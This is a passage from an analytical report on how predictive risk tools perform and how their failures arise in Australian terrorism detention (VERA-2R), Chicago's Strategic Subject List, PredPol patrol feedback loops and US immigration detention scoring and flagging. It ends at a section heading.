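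In reasons published in June 2024, Hollingworth called the failure to disclose this and other expert reports "a serious interference with the administration of justice". She accepted the government lawyers' explanation and apology but described the department's account as "utterly disingenuous". Nobody with personal knowledge of the decisions had given evidence for the department. She found that officials had understood how damaging the report could be. Correspondence included a request that the researchers rewrite it in the department's favour.

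The government's explanations are hard to reconcile. INSLM's *Statement* on the case records that in court the government attributed its failure to disclose the report to error. But Giannini describes talking points, prepared by the department for its minister, which said that the department had considered its legal obligations and that "following this consideration the report was not disclosed". The talking points cited the security risk that terrorist offenders could use the report to manipulate their assessments.

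This concern has some merit, since a prisoner who knows the indicators can try to give the right answers, but it does not justify withholding the study from the defence. Knowing the AUC would not help a prisoner prepare answers, and a court can restrict who sees the sensitive passages. When the department later released the report under freedom of information law, it blacked out the factors that assessors had found most useful and left the accuracy figures in.

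Disclosure might not have changed the result in 2020. Hollingworth had the report and still found an unacceptable risk. But Benbrika had accepted that she could make a supervision order, and detention requires a higher degree of certainty than a supervision order does. Naylor adds that the same non-disclosure affected every Division 105A case after May 2020.

### After the judgment

Hollingworth referred the department's conduct to the monitor, but Donaldson's successor, Jake Blight, replied that the office reviews laws and does not investigate individuals. The government instead appointed Alan Robertson, a former Federal Court judge, to conduct a preliminary inquiry. The Attorney-General's Department released five documents, four only in part, to someone who had asked for Robertson's findings, according to *FOI25/090*, an entry in its log of information requests.

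The government also applied for a new order against Benbrika. 11 St James' *Attorney-General of the Commonwealth v Nacer Benbrika* (2025), a barristers' summary, reports that Justice Elliott allowed Australia's domestic intelligence agency to withhold sensitive information, accepting that disclosing it would be catastrophic for national security.

There was another failure to disclose in the same case. 11 St James' *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2)* (2025) reports that the government handed over an intelligence report and a case note only just before and during the trial. Both were central to the risk assessments and undermined the evidence of the government's own psychiatric expert. Two reviewers checked documents for disclosure, but the process did not require a third opinion when they disagreed, so in practice a single lawyer decided. Elliott said there must be "serious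 questions" about that process.

Department officials confirmed after Benbrika's release that they still used VERA-2R. In November 2024, the government had not yet responded to the recommendation to abolish detention orders. It is unclear whether the court made a new order against Benbrika, or whether the government was still using the tool in 2026.

### Why nobody can calibrate the tool in Australia

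The VERA-2R and Radar developers say that testing how well such tools predict is not feasible. Corner and Taylor reply that researchers routinely do this for ordinary violence. Each side is partly right. The two Australian tests show that researchers can check whether a tool separates people who have already been violent from people who have not. But the researchers chose how many violent people to include in both tests, so the results don't show how many people with a given rating will offend after release. Belton and Cherney note that extremist reoffending is rare in Australia and that there are no data on it.

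Suppose Australia attached a probability to each rating and released 30 people rated "high". Even if none of them committed a terrorism offence, the true rate for such people could be as high as about 10 per cent. If the true rate were 3 per cent, researchers would have to follow about 1,100 people with the same rating to estimate it to within one percentage point. Donaldson considered the actual group too small for statistical analysis.

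Combining different kinds of extremists would give a larger sample, but the results may not apply well to any one kind. In Belton and Cherney's sample, 44 people were Islamist and six were far-right, and their activities ranged from planning attacks to raising money. A rate calculated for the whole group might be wrong for a far-right attacker working alone. Adding cases from other countries or earlier decades would bring back the unstable rates seen with Static-99R.

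Detention also prevents researchers from observing what the people courts consider most dangerous would do if released, as it did in New York before the Baxstrom ruling. Supervision orders let researchers observe some outcomes, but the orders' conditions may prevent others.

### What defenders say the tool is for

Corner and Taylor state that a tool with weak predictive validity can still help professionals explain a person's risk, plan how to manage it and think through scenarios, though their experiment did not test those uses. Belton and Cherney suggest that case managers could focus on factors such as grievance and dehumanisation, and call for tools that address people's needs and help them leave extremism. A checklist can at least remind a busy psychologist to ask about a prisoner's family.

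Even these uses need their own evidence, because changing a predictor such as grievance may not change the outcome, as Prins and Reich argued about other tools. Still, choosing the wrong counselling programme does much less harm than wrongly holding someone in prison for three years.

This defence supports using VERA-2R to plan a prisoner's release, but it gives a court no reason to treat the overall rating as evidence that the prisoner should stay in prison, because "unacceptable risk" is a claim about what someone will do.

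## Chicago's Strategic Subject List and feedback between scores and policing

Terrorism is too rare in Australia for anyone to calibrate VERA-2R there, but shootings in Chicago are common enough to count. Chicago police scored about 400,000 people for their risk of being involved in a shooting. However, the officers who could see the scores also made the arrests that would show whether the scores were right. This creates a feedback loop in which scores direct police attention, and the police then use the resulting records to rescore people or test the scores.

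### One score for victims and shooters

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes six versions of a model built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The department used the model from 2012 with $3.8 million in federal grants. The first five versions produced the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth, launched in January 2019, sorted people into risk tiers. The models estimated whether someone would become a "party to violence," meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, in the next 18 months.

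Version 5 used these inputs:

- times the person had been the victim of a shooting
- times the person had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- age at latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violence
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if their only arrest was for a minor, non-violent offence. Gunshot victims who had never been arrested did not get one, because the department had no identification number for victims. South Side Weekly found a man with the highest possible score who had four drug arrests but had never been shot or arrested for violence.

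### How possible victims became suspects

The version police piloted in 2013 was simpler. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation in *Predictions put into practice*. The model counted a person's links to homicide victims through joint arrests. A direct link meant that the person had been arrested with someone who was later killed, and an indirect link meant that the person and the victim had a co-arrestee in common. From these two counts, the model estimated only the person's own risk of being killed, although the department also wanted to find likely shooters.

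Police headquarters reviewed the results and sent district commanders a list of 426 people. It called these people "persons of interest" but gave the commanders little guidance on what to do. Most commanders told their officers to make contact with the people listed, at home or when they happened to see them. At some management meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain them for long periods. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal programme of visits that offered social services.

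The department refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues looked for similar people who were not on it. They could find them because headquarters had left out some people with high scores, and some districts had listed people with fairly low ones. They built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, links and other recorded facts. They then compared the two groups over the following year.

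| Outcome | Rate on the list relative to comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The list did not measurably protect anyone, but people on it were nearly three times as likely as a comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6.7. The comparison could also have missed differences between the groups that were not in police records.

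Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the extra arrests came from police attention provoking more violence. People on the list had more contact with police, but that contact did not explain the arrests. The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This meant that they used estimates of who might be killed to find leads on killers. According to Fortune (2016), John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed the way police had carried out the programme more than the idea behind it. The article also quotes a commentator who called the list a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list".

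The list predicted homicide very poorly. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after it came out, and three of the victims were on it. That means 0.7 per cent of the 426 people listed were killed, compared with 0.4 per cent of the 17,754 others with links to a homicide victim. The list probably did not cause the drop of about four homicides a month that the city saw after it appeared, because the researchers found similar drops when they moved the start date to various months before the list existed.

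Later versions still did not make clear whether a high score marked a likely victim or a likely offender, and this ambiguity had more serious consequences. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports. District commanders could use a high score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. Police and social workers also visited people with high scores to warn them and offer help, and anyone they warned could face harsher charges after a later arrest. Being shot could therefore raise a person's score, which could contribute to a heavier charge if they were later arrested. Chicago magazine reported that police denied using the list to question or arrest people, although official documents showed otherwise.

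A warning visit could also put someone in danger. Robert McDaniel was 22 and had no record of violence when police visited him because of the list, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Neighbours came to believe he was an informer. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* blames the police attention for his being shot and calls the case a self-fulfilling prophecy. One case cannot show how often this happened, but the shooting would have counted as a correct prediction by the model.

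### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General called the scores unreliable, meaning that they were not a sound basis for police work. It did not measure how well they predicted shootings. It mainly objected that the department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Since each score covered 18 months, the forecasts had expired by early 2018, but officers could still see them. Someone arrested for the first time in 2017 had no score.

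A small share of people had records with obvious errors, such as a missing age, crimes dated after the person's death, or more weapons incidents in the last four years than in the last ten. A more widespread problem was that the models treated every arrest as if the person had committed the crime. An arrest raised the score even if a court acquitted the person or prosecutors dropped the charges. The Inspector General recommended that any future model distinguish arrests that led to convictions from those that did not, and consider whether prosecutors had brought charges. This would help people whom police had wrongly arrested, though convictions still depend on whom police arrest.

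Many officers did not know what a score meant. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16 per cent as gang members. The only training material for commanders described version 3. Every officer could see the scores, and the department shared them with prosecutors, the county sheriff and the mayor's office without monitoring how they were used.

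Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department was already using version 5 when RAND published its evaluation of version 1, so the findings came too late to affect version 1. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal grant ran out. It had never obtained the algorithm from the university and could not have continued without it.

### How patrols create the records

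Feedback is easier to analyse in software that scores places. The best-known program, PredPol (later called Geolitica), divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and picks the ones with the highest predicted crime for each police shift. It models crime like earthquakes and their aftershocks:

rate at time t = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the usual rate in that square. Each recorded crime, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the prediction. The size of the rise depends on θ, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula contains nothing about how police learned of the crime, which allows this loop:

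1. The software predicts more crime in one district than in another.
2. Police send more patrols there.
3. The patrols discover crimes, such as drug possession, that nobody would otherwise have recorded.
4. The police add these crimes to the data.
5. The software raises its prediction for that district.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process with an urn model. Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two districts the crime was recorded in. Every day, one officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. A district with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits.

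Suppose that both districts have the same crime rate and start with two records each. Days without a discovery change nothing, so this invented run shows only the days when the officer finds a crime:

| Discovery | District | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next visit is to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | B | 4 | 3 | 57% |
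| 4 | A | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 5 | A | 6 | 3 | 67% |

District A now gets two-thirds of the visits because of a few chance draws. As records accumulate, each new one changes the balance less, so the effect of those early draws becomes permanent. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the districts' starting numbers of records. With two records each, there is a 31 per cent chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the visits, although crime is equal. If past policing left the districts with unequal starting records, each district's average long-run share equals its starting share, even though their crime rates are the same.

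When the rates differ even slightly, the model has a more extreme result. If a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time, B eventually gets all the visits. A simplified version, in which police allocate 1,000 visits each month in proportion to the previous month's discoveries, makes the reason clear:

| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Found in A | Found in B |
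|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The allocation in month 2 is correct, since B has 52.4 per cent of the crime and gets 52.4 per cent of the visits. But the crimes discovered in B that month reflect both its higher crime rate and its extra visits, so the system counts the same difference twice. The ratio of B's visits to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 every month.

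The speed depends on how quickly the system discounts old records. In the original urn, which keeps every record, two districts starting with ten records each would typically need more than 1,400 records before B's share reached 60 per cent. With a gap this small, the mathematical limit could be irrelevant to any real police force. But PredPol discounts old crimes. When Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost 1 per cent of its balls each day, using estimated drug use in two Oakland districts, the busier district, whose true share was 57 per cent, ended up with all the patrols within 1,000 days.

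### Reported crime and the proposed correction

Most deployed systems also use crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where officers patrol, and this weakens the feedback loop considerably. If reports and discoveries count equally and both follow the true crime rates, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives B a long-run share of 53.6 per cent of visits, close to the correct 52.4. The distortion grows with the gap in crime, so if B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 73 per cent of visits instead of 67.

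Victims' reports can be biased too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used victims' reports instead of arrests. It predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes, whatever the real level of crime.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't change the software. Police would randomly discard some of the crimes they discover, with a larger share discarded in the places they visit most. If 90 per cent of visits go to district A and the rest to district B, police drop 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. Suppose 100 visits uncover nine crimes in A and one in B. After the correction, an average of 0.9 remain from each district, which correctly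 implies equal rates. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. In simulations with the correction, the urn converged on the true rates and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them.

The correction removes the effect of how often officers visit, but not the effect of what they do there. Suppose crime is equal but officers search twice as many people per visit in A, and so discover twice as many crimes. The corrected system would estimate that A has twice as much crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered or reported crime does not follow the true rate. The correction also needs some visits to every district, because it has no data to reweight where police never go. The model also assumes that patrols only record crime, when they may also prevent it.

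### Oakland and Los Angeles

The urn model was a response to a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. In 2016 they applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland police's 2010 drug crime records, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports. They compared the predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Survey data showed similar drug use across racial groups, but the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes the extra patrols would discover, the predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

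PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland simulation as a test of the product. The simulation shows what the algorithm does with records that depend heavily on patrols, but not how often police forces give it such records.

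The main field evidence comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used an experiment that ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and officers did not know which. The algorithm used only data on burglary, car theft and theft from cars. After exclusions, the comparison covered 249 days with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

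The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the squares (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Inside the squares, arrests roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose the locations, but so did recorded crime, because the algorithm had picked busier places. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

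This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not quickly change who was arrested. It does not show that either method was fair, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment was also unsuited to detecting a feedback loop, because police used either the algorithm's maps or the analysts' maps, chosen at random each day. Crimes recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analysts' later choices, and crimes recorded on the analysts' days could influence the algorithm's later predictions. Semsar and colleagues add that the experiment did not examine how patrols became concentrated over long use. Two of the three researchers had also helped develop the algorithm, which is a reason for some caution because developers tend to report better results for risk tools than others do.

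The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible. The Oakland study used an offence that police mostly discover themselves, and it repeatedly added the new discoveries to the data. The Los Angeles study used offences that victims mostly report, and it compared two ways of choosing where to patrol over several months.

### Evidence from systems in use

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) observed part of this feedback loop in an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating squares under the old settings in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones that the old settings would have put on the map.

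Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. They seemed to increase recorded traffic offences, though the evidence for that was weaker. The direction of the feedback therefore depends on which offences police enter into the software. If they enter burglaries, a patrol that prevents one lowers the next prediction for that square, but if they enter traffic offences, a patrol that records more of them raises it. Patrols also widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violence, arrests of white people fell while arrests of Black people did not fall in the same way, and for traffic offences, arrests of Black people appeared to rise.

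Work from 2026 has added more simulations and warnings than direct measurements. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police patrol wherever recorded crime has been densest. Both increasingly concentrated patrols over time. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings and on average treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally in most of them. In some settings the feedback loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol amplified bias faster, although on one of their measures a hot-spot method using only the last month's records changed fastest in five settings. They also had to treat Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true total, so their simulation could not detect bias already in those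 records.

In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of predictive mapping and gives a West Midlands Police model of knife crime as a deployed example, but does not measure a loop there. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) studies police predictions of serious repeat abuse in England and Wales. As with detention, a correct prediction can look like a false alarm if acting on it prevents the abuse. The researchers adjusted for this and still found that officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance.

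### How a loop can pass its own test

In month 26 of the two-district example, the system predicts that 92 per cent of discovered crime will be in B. Police then discover 109 crimes that month, 101 of them in B, or about 92 per cent. The system is almost perfectly calibrated when tested against its own records, although B has only 52 per cent of the crime.

Arrest data can also make a list of people look predictive when it is not. Suppose that 1,000 people are on a list and 1,000 similar people are not, and that 20 in each group shoot someone during the year. Detectives check the list first, so they arrest ten of the shooters who are on it and only five of those who are not. Anyone who uses arrests to test the list will conclude that the people on it are twice as dangerous, even though both groups were equally likely to shoot someone.

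In 2016 Chicago's police defended the list by saying that it included more than 70 per cent of the people shot that year, more than 80 per cent of those arrested for shootings, and 117 of 140 people arrested in a recent raid. *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, a New York Times story syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports these figures. The research group Upturn pointed out that the raid figure might show only that being on the list predicts being raided.

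The figure for victims is harder to dismiss, because police do not choose who gets shot, but it may be weak evidence that the model worked. If "on the list" meant having any score, the list included everyone arrested in the previous four years. In the year of the RAND study, 79 per cent of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a plain list of past arrests would also have included most of them. The developers make a more impressive claim about a later version, that 29 per cent of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how many of those involved were victims and how many were people police had arrested.

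Testing for a feedback loop requires outcome data that do not depend on the score. Upturn suggests surveys of crime victims and hospital records of gunshot wounds. Surveys include crimes that nobody reported to the police, which made up more than half of violent crime in the United States between 2006 and 2010. But they cannot count drug possession, and their samples are rarely large enough to give a rate for a single neighbourhood. Hospital records would show whether people with high scores get shot more often, but not who shot them.

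Randomly assigned patrols would provide another check. If police in the two-district example sent 500 visits to each district regardless of the predictions, they would find about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. Those counts would show that a split of 84 visits to 916 was far out of proportion to crime, but not which district had slightly more of it. Officers would have to search and record in the same way in both places, or the test would reproduce the bias that the correction misses. For a list of people, the equivalent is to hide the scores of a random half from officers and detectives. If police arrested fewer people in that half for shootings, but hospitals treated just as many of them for gunshot wounds, the list would probably be changing whom police arrest more than who is involved in violence.

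## US immigration and border agencies, from a detention score to AI flags

Officers' habits shaped the scoring rules themselves at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whereas police activity in Chicago shaped the records behind the scores. ICE detains people the government wants to deport. The law requires it to detain some, such as people with certain convictions, and lets it release others while their cases continue. Since January 2013, officers nationwide have used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whom to detain, in 350,000 to 450,000 cases a year.

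The scoring rules were secret until Evans and Koulish sued ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). They also asked for the data justifying the choice of risk factors and weights, but DHS released no documents showing where these came from.

### How the RCA works

The RCA is a points system written by officials and uses no machine learning. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checks whether the law requires detention. The software then rates two risks as low, medium or high.

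The public safety rating depends mostly on criminal history. In the first version, each offence added between 2 and 7 points according to its severity. Suspected gang membership added 7. A single charge of drink-driving or domestic violence also added 7, as many as intentional homicide, even without a conviction. The same software left out the extra points for drink-driving and domestic violence when it determined how secure a detention centre a detainee needed.

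The flight rating estimated whether someone would disappear before a hearing or deportation. Having family, a stable address or a lawyer lowered the rating, and breaking the terms of an earlier release raised it.

The two ratings together produced one of four results: release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which is no recommendation. The officer then agreed or disagreed, and a supervisor made the final decision.

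### One man under three sets of rules

Suppose ICE picks up a man after a traffic charge. He has one traffic conviction from three years ago. He crossed the border without permission long before 2014, has lived at the same address for two years with his wife, a US citizen, and has a lawyer. Applying the published rules to these facts gives a different result depending on the date:

| Rules from | Public safety | Flight | Recommendation |
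|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 points, low | −5 points, low | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 points, medium | −10 points, low | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 0 points, low | −3 points, low | Release |

In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the "low" public safety band from 4 points to 3, which moved the man, who had 4 points, to medium risk. In February 2015 it stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, and he was low risk again. This is a form of drift in which officials change the criteria for a label but keep its name.

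Not every edit was harsh. Dropping traffic offences probably made the score a better measure of danger, and the 2014 rules gave more credit for family and a settled home. But ICE justified the 2014 changes mainly as a way to reduce overrides. Supervisors had been overriding the tool in 25 per cent of cases in February 2013, often because local offices refused bond to anyone with a drink-driving record. Headquarters told field offices that the new scoring would fit the decisions officers were already making. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had relied on those decisions rather than on evidence that people rated low had gone on to commit crimes after release.

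Officers cannot use a tool adjusted in this way to find their own mistakes. If supervisors detain harmless people and the designers raise those people's scores to match, the tool's recommendations will match supervisors' decisions more often but may become less accurate.

In February 2015, ICE went further and edited the flight score to reflect the Obama administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals for deportation. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for a "high" rating. The remaining credits for family and home totaled 6 points, so a recent arrival could get down to 8, or "medium", but never to "low". The cutoff date came from enforcement policy, and nobody had shown that people who arrived in 2014 were more likely to abscond than people who arrived in 2013. In the same edit, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone.

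ICE did have some outcome data it could have used. The DHS inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) covers a programme that supervised released people electronically. Of the 17,524 people whose participation ended in 2012, 4.9 per cent had absconded and 4.0 per cent had been arrested. But ICE counted these events only while someone was in the programme, and it had begun taking people out before their cases finished. The inspector general also judged the RCA "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

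### The removal of the release option

The RCA last recommended release in New York on 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the option to recommend release. ICE confirmed this but said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*.

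The best evidence is ICE's own records, which the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, filed in court, Hausman (2020) analysed 20,433 decisions by the New York field office. The tool had not recommended bond there since 13 February 2015, despite ICE's claims about its abilities. The table shows what happened to people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. The last column gives the detention rate for everyone.

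| Year | Rated low on both | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond | Detained without bond, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 44% | 60% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 35% | 60% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 58% | 94% |
| 2017 | 244 | 61% | 85% | 97% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0% | 96% | 98% |

By 2018 a low rating made almost no difference to whether someone was detained. The law required detention for some of these people, but that cannot explain the rise in detention. In 2018 the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 people rated low on both risks. It referred the other 144 to a supervisor, and the office detained 158 of the 163 without bond. Reports that the tool now "always" recommended detention were therefore not quite right, at least for this group in New York, because it had stopped making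 recommendations for most of them and left the decision to supervisors.

The table also shows that the biggest jump in New York came in 2015, two years before the edit that attracted attention. By then, the people ICE was arresting tended to have more serious criminal records. That explains part of the jump in the last column but not the jump among people rated low on both risks, although there were only 124 of them that year.

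Officers had also begun to reject the RCA's advice before ICE changed the tool. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found that New York supervisors overrode it for about 15 per cent of people with a low public safety rating in February 2017 and almost 40 per cent in May. ICE removed the release option in June, and the override rate fell quickly. The RCA would have seemed to improve to anyone who judged it by how often officers agreed with it, as ICE reportedly did.

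Detainees sued in 2020, alleging that the New York office had adopted a blanket policy of refusing release around the time of the software change, according to CounselStack's *Velesaca v. Wolf*. If so, the New York figures combine the effects of the policy and the tool. UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020) records that the judge ordered the office to return to individual decisions. ICE settled in 2022 but denied ever having a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

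In March 2025 the detainees' lawyers told the court that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). Most of that period fell under the Biden administration. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, an account from the detainees' side, reports that a judge has since ordered ICE to comply and placed it under continued monitoring.

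### Flags based on routes, finances and addresses

Much less is public about the department's newer systems, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

The best-known flagging programme belongs to the Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation published by PBS, describes cameras that record number plates and an algorithm that flags vehicles by origin, destination and route. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the programme has run under administrations of both parties and that the agency has also had access to plate data from other police forces and private companies. SAN's *Border Patrol using predictive intelligence program to track Americans' 'suspicious' travel patterns*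 reports that CBP defends the programme as legal. The programme's existence is therefore well established, but how its algorithm weighs a route is not public.

The Border Patrol's program for tracking drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns was originally aimed at smuggling near the border, according to San Antonio Observer's *Border Patrol Tracking Drivers With ‘Suspicious’ Travel Patterns*, but it now covers traffic around cities as far inland as Chicago and Detroit. A route that is unusual near the Rio Grande may be ordinary in Illinois, so even a rule that worked at the border would need to be tested again inland.

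Smuggling is also rare among drivers. If 1 in 10,000 vehicles on the monitored roads were smuggling something, smugglers would have to be about 1,100 times as likely to be flagged as other drivers for one flag in ten to be right, by the likelihood ratio formula used earlier for pretrial tools. The true base rate is unknown and could be much higher on some roads, but a flag based on routes alone would have to be extremely selective, or most drivers stopped because of it would be innocent.

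The obvious way to validate the flags would be to check what officers find when they stop flagged vehicles. But in a letter to CBP, Senator Markey's office says that agents, or local police acting for them, stop these vehicles on a pretext. If the record of a fruitless stop mentions only a minor traffic offence, nobody will count it as a false alarm unless the agency keeps a separate record of which flags led to which stops. Successful stops are more likely to become public because they lead to court cases. It is unclear whether the Border Patrol keeps such a record or has published any validation.

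The evidence for the reported use of financial records is thinner. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026), a critical essay, summarises a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media. According to that report, DHS has "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" that flag people for stops and searches because of their "financial activity patterns". The summary does not specify which crime the patterns are meant to predict, and without a defined outcome nobody can judge whether a flag is correct.

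A third system, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), helps ICE decide where to look for people to deport. Palantir, a data analytics company, built it. The evidence for this system is firmer because 404 Media published its user guide and an ICE officer's testimony from an Oregon court case. Laperruque writes that ELITE combines government and commercial data into files on possible targets, maps the targets and gives each an "Address Confidence" score. The officer testified that a raid was based on an ELITE lead and that he did not know what data the system used to make its recommendations.

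ELITE's score predicts whether a person is at an address, not whether they will cause harm. This makes it unusually easy to validate. If officers recorded every visit, and if the score is meant as a percentage, ICE could check whether they found the person at about 80 in 100 addresses with a score of 80. It is unclear whether ICE has done this. Even a perfectly calibrated address score would not show whether the person is dangerous, and it would give no information about the neighbours whom officers question when they use the map to choose an area to raid.

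### "High-impact" AI and the department's exemption

Federal rules do require safeguards for some AI systems. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which largely continued protections from the Biden administration, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). An AI system counts as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must assess the system's effects, train its staff, let affected people appeal and give the public a way to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

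Under the memorandum, certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not. DHS did this for several tools in its inventory of AI uses. According to Froude, DHS reasoned that staff did not fully rely on the AI's output when making decisions. One of these tools is a surveillance tower, made by the defence company Anduril, that detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents. In the inventory entry, which Froude quotes, DHS argues that the system only alerts agents to the presence of something it has learned to recognise.

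Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it, and that the towers' alerts determine where armed agents go. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

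DHS's argument is stronger for the towers than Froude allows. An agent who receives a tower alert can look at the image and see whether it shows a person or a cow, so human review is a real check on the AI. Review may provide almost no check on a flag about a car's route, because a picture of a car on a highway doesn't show whether it is being used for smuggling.

The wording of M-25-21 is also a problem for the department. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so a tool can qualify even if an officer weighs other things as well. "We do not fully rely on it" is therefore not a sufficient answer, because the rule is not limited to AI that decides alone.

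### Whether human review changes the outcome

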